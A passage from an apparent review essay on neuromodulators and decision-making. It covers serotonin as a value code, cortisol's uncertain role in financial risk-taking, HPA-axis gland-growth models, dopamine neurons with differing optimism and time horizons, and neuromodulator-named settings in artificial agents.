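V is the value of the situation, u is a running average of the neuron's recent firing, and A is the strength of adaptation. If V stays constant, u approaches V and firing settles at V. In the table below, A and the resting value are both 1.

| Event | V | u | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A cue for reward begins | 2 | 1 | 3 |
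| The neuron adapts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The animal consumes the reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The animal returns to rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A punishment begins | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The punishment continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The punishment ends | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A neuron that signals value can also seem to respond to punishment because it fires a burst when the punishment ends. Value rises then, and adaptation exaggerates the rise. The rule also explains why an unexpected reward causes a stronger response than an expected one. With no earlier cue, the jump in value coincides with the response to the reward itself. Expectation makes no such difference for punishments because the response depends on how quickly they end.

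Harkin and colleagues compared the rule with versions of the older theories. The rule explained about 75% of the variation in the neurons' average firing over the course of a trial, compared with 64% for the next best model, a surprise signal with adaptation added. Much of this evidence comes from the same 37 neurons. The effect of recent rewards was also small, with average firing rising by only about 0.1 spikes per second when the share of recent trials with a reward went from half to all. Only eight neurons individually showed a significant effect, and two of those fired less after more reward.

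A follow-up study, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, found that the neurons' activity reflected rewards over about 100 trials on average, or 10 to 20 minutes. Over such a long period, value is hard to separate from thirst, which falls as a mouse drinks. The mice's licking depended mostly on more recent rewards, so this signal does not obviously control that behaviour.

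The value code gives a single explanation for many of the recordings, and it may also explain one of the main results in favour of opposition. Value falls while an animal consumes a reward, so serotonin should fall then even if it does not act as dopamine's opponent. The cue before the reward is a better test, because the value code predicts a rise in serotonin at the cue and the opponent model does not. The results might also differ between brain areas.

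The value code explains the effects of stimulation less well. If stimulation made a mouse's situation seem more valuable, it should have lengthened waiting for a 25% chance of three pellets about as much as for a 75% chance of one. Harkin and colleagues also leave open how the brain uses the value signal to control learning or behaviour. Their proposal therefore unites theories of what makes serotonin neurons fire, but not theories of what serotonin does to other cells.

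The best-supported account of serotonin neuron firing is that it reflects value combined with value's rate of change, though this needs testing on many more neurons. An artificial agent that already estimates value could easily compute this signal, but the theory does not specify which setting the signal should adjust.

The best-supported rule for controlling behaviour is to keep waiting while the probability of a reward, multiplied by its size, exceeds the penalty for waiting. If the reward is worth 10 and the penalty for further waiting is 4, the agent should wait as long as it thinks the probability is above 40%. As this rule predicts, the mice waited longer for larger rewards at every probability. Stimulation acted as if it raised their estimate of the probability when the probability was already high. A second laboratory has confirmed that stimulation increases patience, but the evidence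 about confidence in the reward comes mainly from Doya's group. An agent with frozen weights could use the rule if it kept an explicit estimate of the probability. Raising γ would be a poor substitute, because it would also make the agent wait longer for unlikely rewards.

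## Does cortisol set a threshold for taking risks?

Doya's scheme doesn't assign any chemical to the amount of risk an animal will accept. Cortisol is a natural candidate because it rises in uncertain or threatening circumstances and can stay high for weeks. In *From molecule to market*, Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai suggested that "cortisol codes for risk". This could mean that cortisol rises when a person's surroundings become risky, or that it changes how much risk the person takes. The evidence that cortisol rises with risk is reasonable. The evidence that it controls risk-taking comes mainly from one careful experiment, and other experiments have produced conflicting results.

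### From the hypothalamus to the adrenal glands

Under stress, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases CRH (corticotropin-releasing hormone). CRH causes the pituitary gland, just below it, to release ACTH (adrenocorticotropic hormone) into the blood, and ACTH causes the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol then suppresses the release of CRH and ACTH, so it limits its own rise. This loop is called the HPA axis, after the hypothalamus, pituitary and adrenal glands.

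*Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) explains that cortisol affects the brain at more than one speed. Some effects begin within minutes, while those that depend on changes in gene expression usually appear about an hour after stress begins. Cortisol has two kinds of receptor in the brain and binds to one about ten times as strongly as to the other. The high-affinity receptors are largely occupied even at rest. The low-affinity ones, called glucocorticoid receptors, are activated mainly at cortisol's daily peak and during stress. A large rise in cortisol therefore differs from a small one in the kind of effects it has, as well as in their strength.

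### Why cortisol stays high after long stress

After a long period of stress, the system takes longer to recover than the lifetimes of its hormones would suggest, as Karin, Raz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A new model for the HPA axis explains dysregulation of stress hormones*. Half of any CRH disappears from the blood in about 4 minutes, half of the ACTH in 20, and half of the cortisol in 80, so the system should recover within hours if nothing else were involved. But in people recovering from anorexia or alcohol abuse, and in women who had recently given birth, cortisol returned to normal while the ACTH response to a dose of CRH stayed weak for weeks.

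Their explanation is that CRH and ACTH also make the glands grow:

rate of change of C = C × (k₁ × CRH − w₁)

rate of change of A = A × (k₂ × ACTH − w₂)

C is the mass of the pituitary cells that release ACTH, and A is the mass of the adrenal cells that release cortisol. Each k sets how strongly the hormone makes the cells grow, and each w is the rate at which they die. The cells have half-lives of about 6 and 12 days, so the glands take weeks to change size.

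A gland stops growing only when it gains tissue as fast as it loses it, which happens at just one level of the hormone that stimulates its growth. During prolonged stress, CRH and ACTH must therefore return to their usual levels, while cortisol stays high because the adrenal glands have grown.

*Major depressive disorder and bistability in an HPA-CNS toggle switch* gives a simplified model that can be calculated by hand. If u is the amount of stress and every quantity is 1 at rest, CRH settles at u divided by cortisol, ACTH at C × CRH, and cortisol at A × ACTH. The table shows what happens when stress rises to 4 for several months and then stops.

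| Moment | Stress u | Pituitary mass C | Adrenal mass A | CRH | ACTH | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stress begins | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After months of stress | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Stress ends | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| About four weeks later | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the stress ends, the enlarged adrenal glands still produce twice the normal amount of cortisol. This suppresses CRH, so the pituitary cells shrink below their normal mass. Four weeks later, the small pituitary offsets the large adrenal glands, so cortisol is normal again, but ACTH is only half its usual level, as in the recovering patients. Both glands then take months to return to their original size.

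The full model also includes feedback through the glucocorticoid receptors. This feedback limits adrenal growth when cortisol is high, so the changes should be smaller than in the table. Karin and colleagues found that when this feedback is weak, as is common in depression, the disturbance after stress is worse. They also found that slow changes in receptor sensitivity, in the stress itself or in the removal of cortisol could not explain why ACTH stayed low after cortisol had recovered.

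In this model, the level at which cortisol settles depends on stress averaged over weeks. According to *Hormone circuit explains why most HPA drugs fail for mood disorders*, the glands also change size until they cancel the effect of most drugs meant to lower cortisol. *Timescales of Human Hair Cortisol Dynamics* found that the model could turn randomly timed stress into swings in cortisol lasting about a year, like those measured in people's hair, so high cortisol on a given day may have little to do with that day's events.

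### Eight days of extra cortisol

The idea that cortisol affects financial risk-taking grew out of a study of 17 male traders in London. In *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, Coates and Herbert (2008) found that a trader's cortisol rose with the variance of his results and with market volatility. National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* notes that the study lasted only eight days and fell in an unusually calm period. Coates and Herbert measured hormones without altering them, so they could only suggest that lasting high cortisol might change how much risk traders took.

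*Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues, 2014) tested that suggestion in 20 men and 16 women aged 20 to 36. The researchers used hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, to try to reproduce the 68% rise that the traders had experienced over eight days. Twenty-eight volunteers took hydrocortisone in one period and a placebo in another, with a break between, and the other eight took a placebo both times. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking what. The researchers matched the daily dose to body weight and divided it into three capsules.

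The volunteers chose between pairs of lotteries for real money on the first and last days of each period. On the first day, 90 minutes after the first capsule, their cortisol was 235% higher than on placebo. Over the following week it averaged 69% higher.

The researchers measured risk aversion by how quickly the subjective value of extra money declined. In the simplest version of this approach, x pounds have a subjective value of xʳ, and a lower r means more caution. On placebo, r was 0.50, which gives £100 a subjective value of 10. A coin flip for £100 or nothing has an average subjective value of 5, the same as a guaranteed £25. After eight days of hydrocortisone, r fell to 0.35, and the same coin flip was worth a guaranteed £14. The much larger rise in cortisol on the first day had no significant effect.

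The volunteers' choices showed the same change. One lottery had an average payoff of £64 and a variance of 98, while the other had an average of £71 and a variance of 885. Under the rule that subtracts λ times the variance from the average payoff, a person should choose the safer lottery when λ is above 7/787, or about 0.009. More volunteers chose the safer lottery after sustained cortisol than on placebo.

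The experiment is good evidence about cortisol itself, since heart rate, testosterone and oestradiol didn't change significantly. Cortisol normally peaks in the morning and falls through the day, but three doses a day kept it high into the evening, as in people under chronic stress. However, the loss of this daily rhythm, rather than the higher average level, might have made people cautious. The lotteries also offered only gains, so the result may not apply to choices where people could lose money.

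### Single doses

Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, found the opposite effect with a single dose. They gave 34 young men 100 mg of hydrocortisone and tested them an hour later in a simulated stock market. The men put 70% more money into volatile stocks than on placebo, but no more into stable ones. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking* notes that cortisol didn't make them more optimistic about prices, which suggests it directly affected their appetite for risk.

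Sarmiento and colleagues suggest that single-dose experiments have conflicting results because of timing. In their view, risk-taking increases only once cortisol has had time to change gene expression. The table lists the experiments in their review that tested risk-taking after a drug that acts like cortisol, along with the first-day result from Kandasamy and colleagues.

| Time after dose | Drug | Effect on risk-taking |
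|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Hydrocortisone, 10 mg | Less, when only gains were possible |
| 45 minutes | Hydrocortisone, 20 mg | None |
| 60 minutes | Cortisone, 50 mg | None |
| 60 minutes | Hydrocortisone, 100 mg | More |
| 85 minutes | Hydrocortisone, 20 mg | More |
| 90 minutes | Hydrocortisone, dose set by weight | None (Kandasamy and colleagues) |
| 120 minutes | Hydrocortisone, 40 mg | More |
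| 150 minutes | Fludrocortisone, 0.4 mg | More |

The pattern is suggestive, but the 90-minute result doesn't fit it. The two experiments at 60 minutes also disagree, although the one that found no effect had only 11 participants and used half the dose. Fludrocortisone acts mainly on the high-affinity receptors, so it isn't a straightforward substitute for cortisol. Even if the explanation is right, the effect would have to reverse between a few hours and eight days to fit the greater caution that Kandasamy and colleagues found.

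Single doses may also affect patience. Riis Vestergaard (2018) found that 15 minutes after taking 10 mg of hydrocortisone, men strongly preferred smaller, sooner rewards, but after 195 minutes they did not. Cortisol may therefore briefly lower the discount factor γ as well as affect risk-taking.

### Separating cortisol from stress

Stress also releases adrenaline and norepinephrine, which act within seconds. Researchers can use drugs to separate the effects of these two hormones from those of cortisol. Sarmiento and colleagues found no effect on risk-taking in experiments with yohimbine or reboxetine, which increase norepinephrine. Propranolol, which blocks some norepinephrine receptors, may make people less sensitive to large losses.

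The two systems can also act together. In one experiment, 20 mg of hydrocortisone and 20 mg of yohimbine, taken together, reduced loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Neither drug did so alone, and a similar experiment with 10 mg of each found no effect. Stress may therefore change choices in ways that cortisol alone doesn't.

Experiments with real stress give no consistent answer. In a common laboratory test, people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. Studies that followed this test with the same game, in which players earn money by inflating a balloon that may burst, have found more risk-taking, less risk-taking and no change. Other experiments disagree too:

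- Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two days, using painfully cold water to cause stress. It had no effect on their choices.
- *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner* offered people a sure 10 Swiss francs or a chance of winning 20. Soon after stress, they accepted a lower chance of winning than unstressed people did. The difference later disappeared.
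- *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) found that people gambled less soon after stress, and attributes this to the fast-acting part of the stress response.
- Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, found that people gambled less for gains two hours after stress, but not to avoid losses. They tested only 26 people.

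Stress might also make choices more random, so that cautious people look bolder and habitual gamblers look more cautious. Sex differences don't explain the conflicting results. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* cites some studies in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, and others that found the reverse or no difference.

Meta-analyses have not found a general effect of cortisol on risk-taking. One by Starcke and Brand found that stress increased risk-taking on average, but *Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) pooled 66 results from 3,933 people and found no association with cortisol. The average effect was −0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.09. *Individual differences in risk taking and endogeneous levels of testosterone, estradiol* (Kurath and Mata, 2018) had also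 found no association with natural cortisol levels, with a correlation of −0.01.

These results are strong evidence that people with more cortisol don't generally take more or fewer risks, but weaker evidence about sustained rises in cortisol. Effects that reverse over time can cancel out in an average across studies, and a person with naturally high cortisol may not be far above their own normal level. Kandasamy and colleagues found that changes in each person's cortisol predicted caution during the eight-day treatment.

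Studies of patience also find different results for stress and cortisol. Hydrocortisone affected how much people discounted delayed money 15 minutes after they took it, but *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) found no overall effect of acute stress.

### Stress follows uncertainty

A regulator also needs an input. de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, tested whether uncertainty could be that input. On each of 320 trials, 45 people saw one of two rocks and predicted whether a snake was hiding under it. Each time there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock. Correct predictions earned money but couldn't prevent shocks. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so people had to keep learning.

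The researchers used a learning model to estimate what each person believed about the next trial. They then compared three kinds of uncertainty: the randomness of the outcome, doubt about the true odds, and doubt about how stable those odds were. People's ratings of their own stress followed the randomness of the outcome most closely:

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the believed chance of a shock. The formula gives 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. For the same number of recent shocks, people therefore felt more stressed when the chance of a shock was 50% than when a shock was almost certain. Their pupils and sweating also responded to this uncertainty. The number of recent shocks separately affected how stressed they felt.

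People whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also made better predictions. This fits the idea that the stress response is useful, although good learners might just have had a more accurate sense of the odds. People who reported more stress in daily life behaved as if the odds were less stable, which should make them revise their beliefs faster after a surprise. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that stress changes learning.

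Cortisol rose about 20 minutes after the first shocks, too slowly for the researchers to match it to uncertainty on individual trials. The experiment therefore suggests that uncertainty contributes to stress as a whole, but the evidence for cortisol specifically comes mainly from the traders. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) found that an unpredictable stressor produced stronger bodily responses than a standard cold-water test.

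In Yu and Dayan's account, acetylcholine signals known noise, which is the same randomness that stress followed in the snake task. If stress does follow known noise, it could lead an animal to avoid noisy options as well as learn slowly from them. The task couldn't test whether stress leads to avoidance, because people had no way to avoid the shocks.

### Caution or habit?

Stress may also change how people choose. Kandasamy and colleagues cite evidence that it shifts behaviour from planning (working out what each action will lead to) towards habit (repeating what has worked before). For example, suppose a rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar has eaten so much sugar that it no longer wants any. It will stop pressing if it is planning, but carry on if it is acting from habit. The researchers also suggest that stress reduces the search for new options, and note that investors in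 a financial crisis favour familiar assets such as government bonds.

Habit can look like caution because the familiar option is often the safer one, so a person who has stopped exploring will seem less tolerant of risk. Avoiding mental effort can look like caution too. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, the safe option always paid out, while the risky one required people to compare different chances of winning. Stressed people may have chosen the safe option because it was easier to evaluate.

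Neither explanation fits the eight-day experiment as well, because both options in the lottery pairs involved chance and neither was a familiar default. Habit may explain part of stress's effect on investors, but a change in risk aversion is the simpler explanation for the volunteers' choices.

Acute stress can also make people more likely to choose options that look bold. According to *Risk and Reward Are Processed Differently in Decisions Made Under Stress*, it makes people more likely to choose what has previously rewarded them and less able to avoid what has previously gone badly. The review suggests that changes in dopamine may cause this. In the OpAL* model, giving benefits more weight than costs would have a similar effect. A stressed person might therefore repeat a risky choice that was once rewarded, even if their general tolerance for risk has not increased.

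### What a slow accumulator would compute

A moderate rise in cortisol lasting about a week may make people more cautious about uncertain gains, but the claim that cortisol sets the risk threshold is too strong. Even the narrower claim needs testing in a larger experiment that includes possible losses and raises cortisol without disrupting its daily rhythm.

The idea that hard times should gradually make an agent more cautious doesn't depend on cortisol. Biologists use the term *allostatic load* for the cumulative wear on the body from repeatedly or continuously adjusting to stress. Allostatic load differs from the current level of cortisol. In the earlier table, cortisol was back to normal four weeks after the stress ended, but the adrenal glands were still twice their usual size.

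The simplest calculation of this kind is a running average that gradually forgets:

L ← L + (u − L) / T

Here u is today's adversity, L is the accumulated level, and T sets how many days the average covers. The equation has the same form as learning with a rate of 1/T. L can then set the penalty on variance, for example λ = 0.01 × L.

Suppose T is 20 days, adversity is normally 1, and an agent can choose a sure 5 or an even chance of 0 or 12. As before, it prefers the sure 5 when λ is above about 0.028. One day at an adversity of 4 raises L only from 1 to 1.15, so the agent still gambles. If adversity stays at 4 for 30 days, the agent switches to the safe option on day 18. It starts gambling again on the sixth day after conditions return to normal.

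This delay prevents one bad day from changing the agent's behaviour, but it also keeps the agent cautious after the danger has passed. Kandasamy and colleagues point to a related problem in financial markets, where traders may become less willing to take risks during a crash, when buyers are needed most.

A designer would also need a reason to raise λ. An agent that penalises variance already becomes more cautious when its options become more variable, so raising λ for the same reason counts the uncertainty twice. The extra caution makes more sense if past losses have used up the agent's reserves, so that another loss would do more harm. In that case, the accumulator should measure damage or remaining resources instead of uncertainty alone. It could work in an agent with frozen weights if the agent still estimates the spread of outcomes for each option.

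## Does each neuromodulator set one parameter for the whole brain?

Some experiments count against a literal reading of Doya's scheme, in which each neuromodulator sets one parameter. On that reading, extra serotonin would move the same parameter in the same direction wherever it acted. But serotonin made mice wait longer when it acted in the orbitofrontal cortex, and not when it acted in the nucleus accumbens. Norepinephrine helped rats relearn through one frontal area, but when it stayed high in another, they stopped using what they had learned.

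### Receptors and doses

Serotonin acts on at least 14 kinds of receptor. In the prefrontal cortex, the 5-HT1A receptor makes a neuron less likely to fire and the 5-HT2A receptor makes it more likely to. Many neurons carry both, so the same rise in serotonin can quiet one cell and excite its neighbour. The chemistry of learning also varies between regions. *Position Paper* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026), which calls for artificial networks to include neuromodulators, points out that connections in the striatum need dopamine to start learning, while those in the hippocampus depend mainly on a receptor for a different transmitter. A change in dopamine is therefore unlikely to scale learning equally in both regions.

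The size of the dose can matter as much as the place. Suppose a chemical has a helpful receptor that it binds easily and a harmful one that it binds less easily. The share of each receptor that it occupies is

occupancy = level / (level + K)

where K is the level that fills half the receptors. In the table, K is 1 for the helpful receptor and 10 for the harmful one (cortisol's two receptors differ by about as much), and the benefit is the difference between the two shares.

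| Level of the chemical | Helpful receptors occupied | Harmful receptors occupied | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 50 points |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 41 points |
| 20 | 95% | 67% | 29 points |

Researchers call this pattern an inverted U because performance rises and then falls as the neuromodulator's level increases. A drug that doubles the level helps a person who starts at 1 and harms a person who starts at 10. Without it, the two perform equally well, so a performance test cannot show which of them the drug would help.

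### The crab's stomach

The clearest evidence that a modulator's effect depends on what a circuit is already doing comes from crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder's laboratory has studied their stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles, for decades. Researchers have mapped its wiring and can record from individual cells.

Michael Nusbaum and Marder (1989) studied a crab neuron that releases proctolin, a small protein-like modulator. Activating the neuron sped up a slow stomach rhythm but had little effect on one that already ran at about one cycle per second. In lobsters, Marder and Judith Eisen (1984) found that dopamine excites the cell that sets the pace and inhibits two others that normally fire in step with it. Even in a circuit this small, one cannot predict a modulator's effect from its name and a full wiring diagram without also knowing the circuit's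 current state. The ganglion produces rhythms rather than decisions, so these findings don't show which settings matter for choice, but a brain with billions of neurons is unlikely to be simpler.

### One drug, different learners

Kirschner, Molla and colleagues tested whether a drug's effect on learning depends on how well people learn without it (*Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, 2025). Ninety-four healthy adults played a game once without any drug, then once after 20 mg of methamphetamine and once after a placebo. On each trial they saw one of three animal drawings and chose whether to bet on it. A bet won or lost 10 points. Each drawing's chance of winning was between 20% and 80% and changed without warning every 30 to 35 trials.

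The researchers fitted a model in which a surprising outcome raises the learning rate, and a number called eta sets how strongly. A high eta helps a player respond to a real change but also makes the player overreact to a misleading outcome, such as a loss on a drawing that usually wins. Methamphetamine lowered eta from 0.30 to 0.24 on average and did not significantly change β, the consistency of choice. The table divides the players by their score in the first, drug-free game. Its last two columns cover the drawings with noisier odds, starting about ten trials after each change.

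| Score without drugs | Eta on placebo | Eta on drug | Correct choices on placebo | Correct choices on drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 0.33 | 0.24 | 69% | 74% |
| Upper half | 0.26 | 0.23 | 91% | 91% |

On placebo, the weaker players' learning rates rose only 0.01 more after a real change than after a misleading outcome. The drug widened this gap to 0.04. In simulations, players with a low or middling eta scored best, which explains why lowering eta helped players who started with a high one.

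The dependence on baseline is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between the two groups in how far eta fell was not quite significant (p = 0.08), and the drug did not significantly raise total scores. An inverted U would also predict that the stronger players got worse, which they did not, although Kirschner and colleagues suggest that a larger dose might have harmed them. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, methylphenidate mainly helped people with better working memory. Both drugs raise dopamine and norepinephrine. The two experiments may not conflict, because their tasks and measures of baseline ability differed, but knowing that a drug raises these chemicals is evidently not enough to predict who will benefit.

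### Confidence and planning

Neuromodulators may also affect processes missing from Doya's table, such as metacognition and metacontrol. Metacognition here is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Metacontrol means adjusting how one decides, for example by planning more or relying more on habit. Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, gave 30 volunteers propranolol (to weaken norepinephrine's effects), L-dopa (to raise dopamine) and a placebo on separate days.

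In one task, the volunteers judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence. The researchers measured how well each person told the circles apart and how well the person's confidence separated correct answers from errors, then divided the second measure by the first. A ratio below 1, such as 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, means that confidence reflects only part of the information behind the choice. Neither drug changed accuracy. The analysis gave an 81% probability that propranolol lowered the ratio and a 60% probability that L-dopa raised it, so both effects are uncertain, especially the second.

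An earlier experiment found that propranolol improved metacognition. Ershadmanesh and colleagues suggest an inverted U as one possible reason for the difference, since their volunteers did the dot task last and may have been less alert by then. This is plausible, but an inverted U can easily fit opposite results when nobody has measured where on the curve each person started.

The other task separated planning from habit. Volunteers chose among four growers, each of whom sold two vegetables, and demand for each vegetable drifted over time. Suppose a volunteer picks the grower of garlic and lettuce, and the garlic sells. The next choice is between two other growers, only one of whom grows garlic. A planner favours that grower because garlic just sold, whereas a habit learner has no reason to favour either, because it has credited the sale only to the grower it picked.

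Propranolol strengthened this sign of planning and left habit unchanged. Blocking norepinephrine receptors may therefore have improved planning while making confidence less accurate, which is hard to describe as turning one setting up or down. L-dopa strengthened the link between confidence and planning, so people planned more after a confident choice and less after an unsure one. But these effects are tentative, because neither drug changed the weight on planning or habit when the researchers fitted a learning model to the whole sequence of choices.

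### Dopamine neurons that disagree

The best-supported row of Doya's table, in which dopamine carries the reward prediction error, also needs more than one number. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises recordings in which dopamine neurons differed in their reversal point, the size of reward at which a neuron's response changes from a dip to a burst. Neurons with a higher reversal point also gave more weight to good surprises than to bad ones. Researchers could use the whole group's responses to reconstruct the range of rewards an animal might receive.

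The theory behind this is distributional reinforcement learning, which came from artificial intelligence. Instead of one average, an agent learns many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Suppose a neuron helps to learn the value of an even chance of 0 or 12. It moves its prediction V up by a fraction α₊ of each positive error and down by a fraction α₋ of each negative one. The prediction stops drifting when the two balance:

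α₊(12 − V) = α₋V, so V = 12 × α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

| Neuron | α₊ | α₋ | Prediction for the gamble | Prediction for a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 5 |

The neurons' predictions are the same for the sure 5 but differ for the gamble, so the spread between them measures risk. An agent that uses only the balanced prediction takes the gamble. If it mixes in the pessimistic prediction, it switches to the sure 5 once the pessimistic one has more than a third of the weight. Changing the weights can therefore change the agent's attitude to risk without any new learning.

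This is also a better measure of risk than variance. Suppose one option usually gives a reward of 5 but has a 10% chance of giving 15, and another usually gives 7 but has a 10% chance of a loss of 3. Both have a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, so a penalty on variance would lower both equally. The pessimistic neuron's estimate is 5.4 for the first and 4.5 for the second, because only the second can result in a loss.

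Dopamine neurons also differ in their time horizons, meaning how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after delays of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. They recorded 50 dopamine neurons and estimated each neuron's discount factor γ from how its response to the smells shrank as the delay grew. A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second task, which suggests that the time horizon is a property of the neuron rather than the task. Masset told Harvard University that researchers had previously treated this variation as noise.

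Some of the variation follows anatomy. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats had the longest horizons in the lower striatum and the shortest in its upper outer part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes two presumed dopamine neurons in monkeys, one with a best-fitting γ of 0.66 and the other with a γ of 0, which responded as if only the immediate reward counted.

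Using several horizons preserves information that a single one loses. At γ = 0.9 alone, the earlier example's reward of 10 in five steps looks the same as an immediate reward of 5.9. But its values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 differ by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁵ ≈ 18.9, whatever the reward's size. An agent with both values can therefore work out that the reward is five steps away, and then that its size is 10. If rewards can arrive at several times, the agent needs more discount factors to separate them. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combine this idea with the one about optimism, so that the population of dopamine neurons maps both how large future rewards may be and when they may come.

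If every dopamine neuron has its own γ, serotonin can't control patience by setting a single γ, but it could still shift the balance between short-sighted and far-sighted predictions. Nobody has shown that it does. The arrangement would suit an artificial agent, because one that has stored values for both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 can become more patient after training by giving the 0.9 values more weight. If offered a reward of 4 now or 10 in five steps, it would wait whenever those values had more than about 66% of the weight.

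The recordings show that dopamine neurons carry this information, but not that animals use it. In Masset and colleagues' simulations, a second network had to learn to turn the set of values into an answer. Differences between neurons may also have other causes. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* reports that prediction errors were biased upwards or downwards in different parts of the striatum, but leaves open whether this is related to learning a distribution.

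*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that dopamine neurons specialise in different kinds of reward, such as food and water, and that the animal weights each kind by its current need. Suppose the left lever is worth 3 in food and 1 in water, and the right lever 1 in food and 2.5 in water. A hungry rat that gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2 values the levers at 3.2 and 1.5. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the values become 1.6 and 2.7, and it switches levers without relearning anything. The three explanations are compatible, since each neuron could have its own optimism, horizon and preferred reward.

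### The same names in artificial agents

Engineers who borrow the names of neuromodulators disagree on what each one should do. In *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026), a memory system for agents built on language models, norepinephrine sets the learning rate, dopamine sets exploration, and serotonin sets how patiently the system consolidates memories. In *Knobs of the Mind*, Ruan, Fumarola and Torres freeze a trained agent's weights and adjust three numbers while it runs. They name two of the numbers after serotonin receptors, one controlling exploration and the other caution. *NeuroCore* (2026), a theoretical design for an agent that modifies itself, restates Doya's mapping but has its serotonin controller set the discount factor, exploration and the penalties for breaking constraints.

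| Scheme | Dopamine | Serotonin | Norepinephrine | Acetylcholine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doya | Prediction error | Discount factor | Randomness of choice | Learning rate |
| Bering | Exploration | Patience in consolidating memories | Learning rate | Attention to new information |
| Ruan and colleagues | Strength of reward-seeking | Exploration; penalty on risk | None | None |
| *NeuroCore* | Prediction error and curiosity | Discount factor, exploration and constraint penalties | None | None |
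| Li and colleagues | Prediction error; where and when to learn | Discount factor and decision thresholds | Randomness of attention | Randomness of attention |

Exploration is assigned to three different chemicals, and a "norepinephrine" signal may control either learning or choice, so a good result for one such signal is not evidence for another with the same name. ZenBrain's assignment has had no practical test, because no part of the production system uses any of the four settings.

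Designers who borrow from the brain would do better to copy a particular computation, including its input, the setting it changes and the part of the agent it affects, without naming it after a chemical. The biology gives no reason to limit each signal to one setting or use the same value of a setting throughout the agent.

Engineers can still make a good case for simple numbers. An artificial agent has no receptors unless someone builds them, and a softmax rule has a single β. Ruan and colleagues argue that adjusting a few numbers takes almost no computation, works at once and is easy to reverse because the trained weights don't change. A designer can also measure what each number does, which is far harder in a brain. These advantages don't depend on whether serotonin controls exploration in any animal.

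However, changing even a single parameter can have opposite effects in different states. In the earlier softmax example, raising β from 1 to 5 helped the agent because it had given the better option the higher value. If the two values were swapped, the same change would cut its correct choices from 38% to 8%. A regulator that raises β therefore needs some measure of whether the agent's estimates are reliable.

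## Do such signals help artificial agents while they are still learning?

Regulating an artificial agent while it learns can improve its results, especially when its task keeps changing. There is much less evidence that copying neuromodulators causes the improvement. Engineers have built three main kinds of regulator: those that adjust an agent's settings by trial and error, those that imitate a circuit that may regulate learning in the brain, and networks trained to produce the regulating signal.

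### Keeping the changes that pay

Doya's 2002 proposal matched chemicals to metaparameters but did not explain how a brain would find good values for them. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, suggested a method. A regulator adds a small random change to a setting, lets the agent work with it for a while, and compares the recent average reward with a longer-running average. For the inverse temperature β, the rule is roughly

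baseline β ← baseline β + μ × (recent average − long-run average) × random change

where μ sets how far the baseline moves. Suppose the baseline is 2, μ is 0.5 and the regulator adds 0.3. If reward has recently averaged 1.2, against 1.0 in the long run, the baseline rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03. If reward has averaged 0.8, the baseline falls by the same amount. The same rule can tune the learning rate and the discount factor, so the regulator needs no theory of what each setting does.

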